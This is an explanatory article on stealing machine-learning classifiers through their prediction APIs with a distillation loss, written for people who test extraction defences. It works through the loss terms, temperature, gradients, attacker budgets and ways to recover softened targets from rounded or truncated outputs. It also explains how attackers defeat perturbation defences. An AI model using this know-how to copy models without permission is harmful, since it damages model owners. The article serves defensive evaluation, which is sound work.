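# Copying a model with a distillation loss: how the attack works and how to test defences against it

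## How a model can be copied through its answers

In a model extraction attack, someone trains a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries, without access to the original's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The attacker sends inputs, keeps the outputs and trains the copy on the pairs. The model under attack is the source model (papers also call it the victim, target or teacher), and the model the attacker trains is the copy (also called the surrogate, substitute or student).

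An attacker can use a prediction service to collect a model's answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models for their customers, typically for a fee per query. Customers see the inputs and outputs, while the architecture and weights stay on the provider's machines.

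Attackers most often train the copy through knowledge distillation, according to *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a neural network. Engineers developed this technique to shrink their own large models. The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the copy is. A common distillation loss compares the copy's predictions with both the source model's probabilities and a set of labels.

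### What a classifier returns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into cars, garbage trucks and carrots, and a user submits a picture of a BMW. The network's last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

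| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 148.4 | 95.03% |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 7.4 | 4.73% |
| Carrot | −1 | 0.4 | 0.24% |

Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities as they are.

A service can return the whole last column, which is a soft output, or just the word "car", which is a hard label. (The term "hard label" also covers the true class of an input, as a human annotator might record it.) Unlike the hard label, the soft output shows that the model gives "garbage truck" about twenty times the probability of "carrot", which makes sense for a picture of a BMW. Researchers use the term "dark knowledge" for the information in the relative probabilities of the classes that were not the top choice.

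Those probabilities are often tiny, so they have little influence on training. Distillation raises them by dividing the logits by a number above 1, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 3, the photograph's probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the losing classes now have probabilities large enough for a copy to learn from.

### How training measures the gap between two answers

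Two half-trained copies given the same image of a BMW might both give "car" a probability of 70%, but differ on the remaining 30%. Copy A might give 20% to "garbage truck" and 10% to "carrot", while copy B gives 10% to "garbage truck" and 20% to "carrot".

Cross-entropy is high when the copy gives little probability to the classes that the target makes likely. It is the sum, over all classes, of the negative logarithm of the copy's probability, weighted by the target's probability for that class. If the target is the hard label "car", only that class has any weight. Copies A and B both give it a probability of 0.70, so both have a cross-entropy of about 0.36, the negative logarithm of 0.70, and training on that label does not favour either one.

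Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each class, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the source model's probability and the copy's, and multiplies it by the source model's probability. The divergence is the sum of these terms, and it is zero when the two distributions match. It grows fastest when the copy gives little probability to a class that has a high probability in the source model's output. Measured from the soft output in the table, the divergence is about 0.214 for copy A and 0.245 for copy B, so training on soft outputs favours copy A, which ranks trucks above carrots. The difference is small because the two losing classes share less than 5% of the source model's probability. A higher temperature would give them more weight.

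### From compression to copying

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could imitate a large ensemble if it was trained to match the ensemble's logits. Hinton and colleagues instead trained the small model on temperature-softened probabilities, and showed that matching logits is a special case of this method at high temperatures.

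The first experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Only the large network had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, so some of what it had learned from them reached the small network through the soft outputs alone.

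In a second test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. The small network still received the probabilities that the large one assigned to "3" for images of other digits. At first it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its learned bias for "3", which affects how readily it gives that answer, was too low. After the researchers raised the bias by an amount tuned on test performance, it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. This test matters more than the first to anyone guarding a model, because it shows that soft outputs can teach a copy a good deal about a class that never appeared among the queries.

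Distillation also worked at commercial scale, on a speech-recognition model close to the one Android voice search then used. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten networks raised this to 61.1%. A network distilled from those ten, but the same size as the single one, reached 60.8%. Google was copying its own models in all of these experiments.

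The next year Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that outsiders could copy a model through a commercial service. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, and attacked them through the public query interface. Both services returned precise probabilities along with the predicted class. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that applies a known function to a weighted sum of the input's features, each probability gives an equation in the unknown weights. With two classes and *d* features there are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them. Copying a ten-class digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost about seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also recovered a decision tree for credit risk on BigML in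 1,150 queries, by working out which branch each answer came from.

These attacks mostly solved for a model's exact contents, and none used a distillation loss. Equation-solving becomes hard to carry out on deep networks, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so attackers there generally train a copy instead. One result from Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 work still applies, though. They tried the obvious countermeasure of returning only the top class, and copies of several kinds of model still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, although the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries. A label-only attacker trains on these top choices and ignores the probabilities, so any defence that works by changing probabilities has to account for this kind of attacker.

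### What separates distillation from extraction

Legitimate distillation and an extraction attack can use the same training procedure. One difference is whether the person running it has permission. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, identifies intent and legitimacy as the fundamental difference, because developers distil models they have the right to copy and an extraction attacker has no such right. Many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, and alleged breaches by rival developers had become a public dispute by 2026.

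Distillation research commonly assumes that the person training the small model can look inside the large one and has its original training data, as Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers evaluate extraction attacks. An extraction attacker usually has neither, which rules out methods that match a network's internal layers or train both models together, and leaves only methods that use a finished model's outputs. The attacker may also lack true labels for the inputs. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), which proposes a defence for classifiers, assumes this, so its attacker's loss reduces to the KL divergence alone.

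The remaining difference is access to the logits. An owner can read them directly and soften them at any temperature, whereas an attacker gets only what the service returns. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible outputs from least to most revealing: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most probable classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. The logarithms of a full set of probabilities equal the logits apart from a constant shift, which has no effect on the softmax, so a service that returns every probability with many digits gives an attacker nearly everything the distillation loss can use.

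### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy and fidelity measure how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the source model, right or wrong. The two can differ even when the models are equally accurate. If each model gets 90 of 100 inputs right but they fail on different ones, they disagree on 20 inputs and fidelity is 80%. If the copy gives the same wrong answers as the source model, fidelity is 100% and accuracy is still 90%.

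The right measure of a copy depends on the attacker's goal, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without the cost of building one, or wants to stop paying for queries, so the copy needs to be accurate but doesn't need to reproduce the source model's errors. In one of their experiments, the source model had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker had about 130,000 public images to label. A copy trained on the source model's answers placed the right class among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on the public dataset's own labels. This modest gain came from proprietary data the attacker never saw.

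An attacker doing reconnaissance copies a model to prepare a further attack, so the copy has to be wrong on the same inputs as the source model. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The attacker can create them using the copy and then send them to the source model. More of them work when the two models agree closely. Other attackers want to get past a spam or malware filter, or to learn whether a particular record was in the training data.

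Fidelity also has an upper limit. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the source model's exact training set, Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The copies agreed with the source model on only about 93.4% of test images. Giving the copy the same random starting weights and the same order of training examples raised that to 93.7%. On random noise, agreement was about 60%. When testing a defence, a fidelity of, say, 92% is hard to interpret without the figure for an undefended model.

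On commercial services, fidelity and accuracy often don't rise and fall together. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a basic distillation attack on services that recognise emotions in faces. With the same set of face images, fidelity was about 64% against Amazon's service and 84% against Microsoft's. Part of the gap may come from Amazon's use of eight emotion classes where the dataset has seven. Against Amazon's service, the face dataset that gave the highest fidelity also gave the lowest accuracy. A defender who measures only one could easily misjudge how much an attacker has gained.

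### Defences that depend on how outputs behave

Some defences never touch the outputs. A provider can look for suspicious patterns of queries, for instance, or limit how many each account may send. Three other kinds depend on what the source model returns and on what a copy learns from it:

- A perturbation defence changes the returned probabilities so that they make worse training material, ideally without spoiling them for honest users.
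- A watermark is a secret signal that the owner deliberately puts into a model or its outputs, so that the owner can later recognise a copy.
- A fingerprint is a test that recognises a copy by behaviour the source model already had, with nothing added to it.

A perturbation defence is meant to prevent a useful copy. Watermarks and fingerprints provide evidence of copying but don't prevent it, and they help only if the owner can find the copy and query it.

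Perturbation defences, watermarks and fingerprints all rely on assumptions about how the attacker trains the copy. The designer of a perturbation defence expects the attacker to learn from the altered numbers. Ullah and Khojasteh's defence never changes the top choice, so, as they acknowledge, an attacker who uses only the top choice gets the same copy with or without it. The owner of a watermark or fingerprint expects the identifying behaviour to carry over from the source model to the copy, but this can depend on whether the attacker trained the copy to match full probabilities, top choices or a mixture of the two. A defence that did well in tests may have been tested only against the training method its designer expected. Anyone relying on it therefore needs to check whether it still works when the attacker trains the copy with the distillation loss.

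## The loss function, term by term

For a single query, the distillation loss is:

L = α · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q)

Here p_T is the source model's class probabilities at temperature T, and q_T is the copy's at the same temperature. An attacker who receives the source model's probabilities for all classes can compute p_T from them. The copy's probabilities at a temperature of 1 are q. The hard label y is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class.

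The KL term is T² times the KL divergence, and the label term is the cross-entropy CE(y, q). The mixing weight α sets the balance between them, from α = 0, where the copy learns only from labels, to α = 1, where it learns only from the source model's probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes, and the source model's logits for some input are (5, 2, 0). The copy is partway through training, and its logits are (3, 2, 1). The label is class 1, and the attacker has chosen T = 4 and α = 0.7.

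| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, T = 1 | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Source model, T = 4 | 0.569 | 0.269 | 0.163 |
| Copy, T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Copy, T = 4 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |

The KL divergence compares the two rows at T = 4. The three classes contribute 0.173, −0.052 and −0.073, which add up to 0.048. Multiplying by T² = 16 gives a KL term of 0.77. The label term is the negative log of the copy's probability for class 1 at T = 1, so it is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The loss is 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.66.

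### The gradients

The gradient of the loss with respect to the copy's logits shows what the copy learns from this input. For each logit, it gives the rate at which the loss changes as that logit increases. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers logits with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one.

Write z for the copy's logits. By the definition of the softmax, ln q_T(k) = z_k/T − ln Σ_j exp(z_j/T). Putting this into the KL divergence, and using the fact that the source model's probabilities sum to 1, gives:

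KL(p_T ‖ q_T) = Σ_j p_T(j) ln p_T(j) − Σ_j p_T(j) z_j/T + ln Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum of p_T(j) ln p_T(j) does not involve the copy, so its derivative is zero. Differentiating the rest with respect to z_k gives −p_T(k)/T + q_T(k)/T. The factor T² turns this into the gradient of the KL term:

T · (q_T(k) − p_T(k))

The same steps with T = 1, and with y in place of the source model's probabilities, give the gradient of the label term:

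q(k) − y(k)

Both gradients sum to zero across the classes, as Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, point out, because each is a difference between two sets of probabilities that sum to 1. So each term raises some logits at the expense of others. In the example the gradients are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
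| KL term | −0.597 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
| Label term | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Whole loss (0.7 and 0.3) | −0.519 | 0.236 | 0.283 |

Both terms push class 1 up and the other two classes down. The KL term pushes class 3 down harder than class 2, but the label term pushes class 2 down almost three times as hard as class 3.

The difference comes from the logits. The source model puts class 1 ahead of class 3 by 5, and the copy puts it ahead by only 2. For class 2, the leads are 3 and 1. The copy's lead is off by 3 for class 3 and by 2 for class 2, so at this temperature the KL term corrects class 3 more. The label term contains no information about how the source model scores classes 2 and 3. It pushes each wrong class down by exactly the probability that the copy currently gives it, so it pushes class 2 down more than class 3.

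### Why the KL term has a factor of T²

Without the T² factor, the gradient of the KL divergence is (q_T − p_T)/T. A higher temperature shrinks this gradient by increasing the denominator and by bringing q_T and p_T closer together, because both approach equal probabilities for all classes. The gradient therefore falls roughly as 1/T², while the label term's gradient doesn't depend on T.

In the example, the KL divergence without the T² factor would push class 1 up by 0.037 at T = 4 and by 0.0014 at T = 20. The label term's push is 0.335. At T = 20, even if an attacker gave the KL divergence 99% of the weight, the label term's push on class 1 would still be more than twice as large. Multiplying the KL divergence by T² raises its push to 0.597 at T = 4 and 0.575 at T = 20.

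Hinton and colleagues introduced the factor so that they could try different temperatures without upsetting the balance between soft and hard targets. The factor preserves that balance only approximately. *REDistill* (2026), which derives the same factor for a more general divergence, assumes that the logits are centred on zero and small compared with the temperature, and this assumption fails at low temperatures. In the example, going from T = 1 to T = 4 more than doubles the KL term's push on class 1, from 0.281 to 0.597, so an attacker who changes T and leaves α alone still shifts the balance somewhat.

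### How papers write the loss differently

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) write the loss as above, with α on the KL term and T² included, in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*. Others put α on the label term. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) does this with α = 0.3, which gives the same balance as α = 0.7 in the worked example.

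The weights are easy to get backwards. Kim, Oh and colleagues list α = 0.1 as a standard choice, which in their own formula would leave 90% of the weight on the labels. They cite Hinton and colleagues, among others, for this value, but Hinton and colleagues recommended a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets.

Some papers also leave out T². *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) and *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) both do this and put α on the label term. The second paper trains copies to find out whether a given record was in the source model's training data. Leaving out T² matters a great deal when the loss includes both terms. At T = 4, a weight of 0.7 on a KL divergence without T² is equivalent to a weight of 0.7/16, or about 0.044, on one with T². The label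 term's weight is 0.3, so the balance is the same as α = 0.13 in the full formula. Someone who takes α from one paper and code from another could therefore test an attacker who learns mostly from labels while believing that the attacker learns mostly from probabilities.

Many attack papers leave out the label term. Liu and colleagues drop it and set T = 1 to make the copy as similar as possible to the source model. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2020) give a more practical reason for relying on the KL divergence when querying with a substitute dataset: the attacker's images may not belong to any of the source model's classes, so they have no meaningful true label. Two recent defence papers also assume an attacker who uses only the KL divergence. *Caliber* (2026), which tries to control how much a copy costs to extract, sets the attacker's temperature above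 1. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects graph neural networks, uses no temperature.

When the KL divergence is the whole loss, multiplying it by T² doesn't change which copy is best, but it does change the size of the training steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so leaving out T² makes them much smaller at high temperatures. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale their steps and largely cancel the effect. This may partly explain a result in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026), which used neither T² nor a label term and found AdamW much less sensitive to temperature than SGD.

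### High temperatures: matching the logits

As the temperature rises, the KL term turns into a simple comparison of logits. The argument from Hinton and colleagues rests on the fact that exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small. At a high temperature every logit divided by T is small, so with K classes the copy's softened probabilities are approximately:

q_T(k) ≈ (1 + z_k/T) / (K + Σ_j z_j/T)

Subtracting the mean from all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged. Once the logits are centred in this way, the sum in the denominator is zero and q_T(k) is about 1/K + z_k/(KT). The same holds for the source model, whose logits can be written v. The gradient of the KL term then becomes:

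T · (q_T(k) − p_T(k)) ≈ (z_k − v_k)/K

The temperature cancels out, which is another reason T² is the right factor. The result is the gradient of Σ_k (z_k − v_k)²/(2K), so at high temperatures the KL term tends to the squared error between the two models' centred logits, divided by twice the number of classes.

In the example, the centred logits are (2.67, −0.33, −2.33) for the source model and (1, 0, −1) for the copy. The squared differences add up to 4.67, and dividing by 6 gives 0.78. The KL term at T = 4 was already 0.77. The individual gradients take longer to settle:

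| Temperature | KL term | Gradient, class 1 | Gradient, class 2 | Gradient, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.281 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −0.519 | 0.272 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.77 | −0.597 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
| 20 | 0.79 | −0.575 | 0.139 | 0.435 |
| Limit | 0.78 | −0.556 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

At T = 1 the KL term pushes class 2 down harder than class 3, just as the label term does. The order reverses between T = 2 and T = 3. The disagreement between the two terms in this example therefore requires a temperature high enough for the error on an unlikely class to matter, not just soft outputs.

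At the other extreme, Kim, Oh and colleagues show that as T approaches zero, the gradient, corrected for scale, depends only on the two models' top choices. If these are the same, the gradient is zero. Otherwise, training raises the copy's logit for the source model's top choice and lowers its logit for its own. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the KL term from matching top choices towards matching every logit. Matching every logit isn't always better. Hinton and colleagues note that ordinary training hardly constrains a network's very negative logits, so these could be mostly noise, though they could also hold useful information about how the network generalises.

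Hinton and colleagues assumed that both sets of logits had a mean of zero. Chen and colleagues argue that equal means at the start of training are enough, because gradients that sum to zero do not change the mean. But training changes the logits only by changing the network's weights, so the mean for a particular input can still change. In experiments by Kim, Oh and colleagues, the sum of a copy's logits moved further from zero at higher temperatures. This shift does not affect the copy's probabilities, but it matters to an attacker who drops the softmax and compares raw logits.

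### A temperature of 1: one blended target

At T = 1 the loss simplifies in a different way. Both terms now use the same copy probabilities, q. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) equals the cross-entropy CE(p, q) minus the entropy of p, which depends only on the source model. Cross-entropy is also linear in its target, so a weighted sum of two cross-entropies with the same q is a single cross-entropy with a weighted target:

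α · CE(p, q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q) = CE(αp + (1 − α)y, q)

*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (Kim, Ji et al., 2020) states this identity for a loss that uses cross-entropy in both terms. With a KL divergence, the two sides differ by a constant that doesn't affect training.

With α = 0.7, the blended target in the example is (0.963, 0.033, 0.004). The cross-entropy against it is 0.450, and the two-term loss at T = 1 is 0.290. The difference of 0.160 is 0.7 times the entropy of the source model's output, so it doesn't depend on the copy's output. The label term only moves some probability to the labelled class, so a copy that fit this target perfectly would reproduce the source model's answer with slightly more confidence in class 1.

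At any other temperature, the identity fails, because the KL term depends on q_T and the label term on q. In the example at T = 4, the single target that would give the same gradient as the whole loss is (1.184, 0.009, −0.193), which isn't a set of probabilities. This target would also change at every step, since it depends on the copy's current logits.

An attacker who has the correct labels can blend them into the soft targets, or can take a weighted average of two separate objectives, one for the soft targets and one for the labels. Hinton and colleagues found that averaging the objectives worked better. At T = 1, the two methods are the same when both use weights α and 1 − α, so the choice between them only matters at other temperatures.

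### What each term teaches

The KL term trains the copy to reproduce how the source model ranks and spaces all the classes, including those it gives low probability. Soft targets might instead help only because they are less extreme than hard labels and so discourage overconfidence. If so, label smoothing would work just as well, since it takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others.

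Lanzillotta and colleagues compared label smoothing with distillation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained networks of the same design as the source model on different fractions of its training data. With 10% of the images, training on true labels gave 35.4% accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.4 percentage points, and distillation added 25.5. With all the images, label smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation added 2.1. Distillation also helped less when they replaced the soft outputs with the source model's top choices, especially on small fractions of the data. So the relative probabilities of the lower-ranked classes matter most to an attacker with few queries.

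This information is still present when the softened output looks almost uniform. At a temperature of 10, the source models that Frank and Davis tested gave their top class an average lead of less than 0.01 in probability over any other class, and the probabilities of the least likely classes differed by less than 0.0001. Yet copies did worse when they gave every class except the top one the same probability. Such small differences can be useful because, in the logit-matching limit, they remain proportional to the gaps between the logits, which a copy can learn.

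The label term trains the copy to choose one class with certainty. Unlike the KL term, it keeps pushing on the copy's outputs even when they match the source model's exactly. If the copy in the example had the source model's logits, the KL term's gradient would be zero, but the label term would still push class 1 up by 0.054 and class 2 down by 0.047. This is a distortion if the attacker wants an exact replica, but it can help if the attacker wants accuracy. A small network usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found it useful for the network to err in the direction of the correct answer.

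The two terms conflict more when the source model is wrong. Suppose the true label in the example is class 2. The label term then pushes class 1 down by 0.665 and class 2 up by 0.755, while the KL term still pushes class 1 up. With α = 0.7, the combined gradient pushes class 1 up by 0.219 and class 2 up by only 0.064, so the copy moves towards the source model's mistake. With α = 0.5, it pushes class 2 up by 0.262 and class 1 slightly down. A lower α can therefore raise a copy's accuracy while lowering its fidelity.

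An attacker without true labels can use the source model's top choice as y. If the returned probabilities are unaltered, this adds no information, because they already show the top choice. It becomes useful against a defence that perturbs the probabilities but keeps the top choice, because the KL term then trains the copy to match the altered probabilities while the label term's target is unchanged.

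### Other ways to measure the gap

The KL term approaches a squared error on logits at high temperatures, so an attacker could use the squared error directly. Kim, Oh and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with copies of five sizes and no label term. The squared error matched or beat the KL term at every temperature they tested, but its lead over the best temperature was never more than about 0.3 percentage points. For the smallest copy, accuracy was 75.54% with the squared error and 75.51% with the KL term's high-temperature limit. A test that includes a high temperature therefore already covers most of what an attacker could gain from the squared error.

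Other variants change the divergence. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions, so it weights errors by the copy's probabilities instead of the source model's. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, prove that both directions tend to the same logit matching at high temperatures. In the worked example, the two gradients are close at T = 4, where the reverse gradient, with the same T² factor, is (−0.594, 0.191, 0.403). At lower temperatures they can differ a good deal. When Luong and Chen distilled a small GPT-2 language model from a larger one, reverse KL scored 23.2 at T = 1 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, against 19.7 for ordinary KL. After they tuned the temperature, ordinary KL scored higher, with 25.5 against 23.7.

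*Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024) combines a classification loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages the KL divergences from each model's output distribution to the midpoint of the two, so it treats the models symmetrically.

Truong and colleagues made a larger change, in an attack that needs no dataset. A second network, the generator, creates the query images. It learns to produce images on which the source model and the copy disagree, while the copy learns to agree. Both use the ℓ1 loss, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits:

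Σ_k |v_k − z_k|

Truong and colleagues argue against the KL divergence because of its gradient with respect to the query image, which the generator needs in order to learn. Near convergence, each class contributes to that gradient in proportion to the relative gap between the two models' probabilities, which is approaching zero. The ℓ1 loss uses only the sign of each difference, so its contributions don't fade in the same way. They say they can't prove this rigorously without further assumptions, but in their measurements the KL gradient did shrink much more than the ℓ1 gradient as the copy improved.

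The ℓ1 loss produced much more accurate copies than the KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, the source model had 95.5% accuracy, and the copy reached 88.1% with the ℓ1 loss and 76.7% with the KL divergence. On photographs of house numbers, the source model had 96.2% accuracy, and the copies reached 95.2% and 84.7% respectively.

These results don't show that ℓ1 is generally a better loss for attacks. The generator and the copy shared the same loss, so part of the gain may have come from better queries. The KL divergence in the comparison also had no temperature in its formula, so it lacked the logit matching that a high temperature provides. With a fixed set of queries, there is no generator that needs gradients, and the gradient of a smooth loss normally shrinks as the two models converge. But an owner worried about attackers who generate their own queries should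 include the ℓ1 loss in the test, because testing with only the KL divergence could make a defence look stronger than it is.

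## What the attacker needs: outputs, labels and queries

To compute the distillation loss, an attacker needs inputs to send to the source model, the model's outputs for them and, if α is below 1, a label for each input. A defence may work against an attacker who is short of one of these but fail against one who has all three, so a test result is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

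### Writing down the attacker

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe an attacker by three things, written (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the total number of calls the attacker can make. The data budget D is the number of distinct inputs available to send. The interface profile P lists what the service accepts, how the provider processes each answer and what comes back. They designed the scheme for language models, but it carries over to classifiers easily:

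| Part of the description | What to record for a classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget, Q | Total calls to the service | 100,000 |
| Data budget, D | Distinct inputs the attacker can obtain | 50,000 |
| Interface: inputs | Accepted formats, any filter on unusual inputs | Any photograph, no filter |
| Interface: processing | Rounding or truncation of the answers | Four decimal places |
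| Interface: outputs | All probabilities, the top few, or one label | All probabilities |

Q and D are separate because calls and inputs have different costs. An attacker with fewer calls than inputs has to choose which inputs to send, while one with more calls can repeat some of them. Repeats are useless against an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer each time. But if a defence adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can average the answers to repeated inputs to remove the noise. A test that sends each input only once would miss this weakness.

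Libon and colleagues place no limit on what an attacker does on the attacker's own machines. For example, in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) send each image to the source model once, store its answer, and train the copy on many random crops of the image, all paired with that answer. The attacker also chooses the temperature, the mixing weight and the design of the copy. The provider can't control any of these choices, so a fair test has to let the attacker make them well.

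Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. The size of a benchmark dataset is a poor guide to this. Tests should use the interface the provider will deploy and should be repeated whenever that interface changes. In their case study of a defence for language models, a larger query budget or one extra input feature undid most of the protection.

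It also helps to record what the attacker knows about the source model. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) found that copies were worse when their architecture differed from the source model's. A test with matching architectures assumes that the attacker knows the source model's architecture or has guessed it correctly.

### Softening probabilities without the logits

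A classification service normally returns probabilities at a temperature of 1 and keeps its logits private. According to Zhu and colleagues, extraction researchers had overlooked temperature for this reason: the softmax has no inverse, so it seemed impossible to get softened probabilities from ordinary ones. They show that it takes only a logarithm, a division and another softmax. If p is the returned list of probabilities and z the hidden logits, then:

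softmax(ln p / T) = softmax(z / T)

The proof starts from the definition of the softmax, which gives ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ_j exp(z_j). Dividing by T gives z_k/T minus a constant that is the same for every class. Subtracting such a constant doesn't change the softmax, so the two sides are equal. Sets of logits that produce the same probabilities differ only by such a constant, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

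The left-hand side raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the worked example, the source model's logits were (5, 2, 0). Its probabilities are (0.947, 0.047, 0.006), rounded to three decimals and adjusted to add up to 1. At T = 4, their fourth roots are 0.986, 0.466 and 0.278, which add up to 1.730. Dividing by this sum gives (0.570, 0.269, 0.161). Softening the logits directly gives (0.569, 0.269, 0.163). The small difference comes from using only three decimals.

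An attacker can therefore soften the probabilities even when the logits are hidden. Serving probabilities at another temperature s doesn't prevent this either, because the same steps then give softmax(z / (sT)), and the attacker can choose T to compensate. Some tests leave out softening. For instance, Ullah and Khojasteh assume an attacker who trains at a temperature of 1, although the probabilities in their setting would allow any other.

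### What rounding does to the softened target

Softening depends on precise values for the unlikely classes, which rounding distorts most. The third class in the example has a probability of 0.0064. At two decimals, this becomes 0.01 if the service rounds to the nearest value and 0 if it cuts off the remaining digits.

| What the service returns | Returned probabilities | After softening at T = 4 |
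|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.9465, 0.0471, 0.0064 | 0.569, 0.269, 0.163 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.556, 0.266, 0.178 |
| Cut off after two decimals | 0.94, 0.04, 0.00 | 0.688, 0.312, 0.000 |
| Top label only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Rounding to 0.01 causes an error of less than 0.004 in the third class at T = 1. The error grows to 0.015 after softening because the softened target gives that class far more weight. The attacker sees a logit gap of about 4.55 between the first and third classes, when the true gap is 5. A copy trained on this target would still learn roughly the right ordering and spacing.

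A zero in the target is much worse, because any power of zero is still zero and no temperature can restore the class's probability. With the half-trained copy from the worked example, the KL term should push the third class down by 0.366. The rounded target gives 0.305, while the target with a zero gives 1.017, almost three times the correct push. The push never stops, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero. An attacker can replace the zeros with a small positive number, but the softened target then depends on a guess.

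Zeros appear more often when the source model is more confident. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the total probability that three classifiers gave to all classes except the top one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier the median was 0.0000008, so even at five decimals the service would return a 1 and nine zeros for at least half of the inputs. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the median was 0.0004, so at three decimals the service would return a 1 and 199 zeros for at least half of the inputs. On CIFAR-100 the median was 0.006, so at two decimals at most one of the 99 other classes could be above zero for at least half of the inputs.

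Rounding to two decimals doesn't by itself guarantee a given level of protection, because it can remove nearly all the dark knowledge from a very confident model's outputs but little from a less confident model's. Even with the very confident model, the attacker still gets the top choice.

### When the service returns only some classes

Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely classes. The attacker can subtract these from 1 to find the total probability of the remaining classes, but can't tell how it is divided among them. If a service returns two of three probabilities, the subtraction gives the third. When there are many classes, the missing ones can hold most of the probability in the softened target.

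Suppose a service with 100 classes returns only its top five probabilities, one of 0.96 and four of 0.0095. That leaves 0.002 for the other 95 classes. If the attacker divides this remainder evenly and softens the probabilities at T = 4, those 95 classes receive 74% of the target, all of it guesswork. The even split also overstates their share, because the softened total is largest when the probabilities are equal. Frank and Davis found that copies did worse when every class but the top one had the same probability, which suggests that this guess would make the attacker's copy worse.

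An attacker can avoid guessing the missing probabilities by comparing the two models only on the returned classes, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those classes to add up to 1. The ratios between the five probabilities are then correct at any temperature, but the copy learns nothing about the other 95 classes from that input. A test of truncation should include this version of the attack, because a naive treatment of the missing classes could make the defence look more effective than it is.

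If the service returns only the top label, changing the temperature can't recover the probabilities of the other labels. The KL term becomes the negative logarithm of the copy's softened probability for the returned label, so both terms of the loss have the same target.

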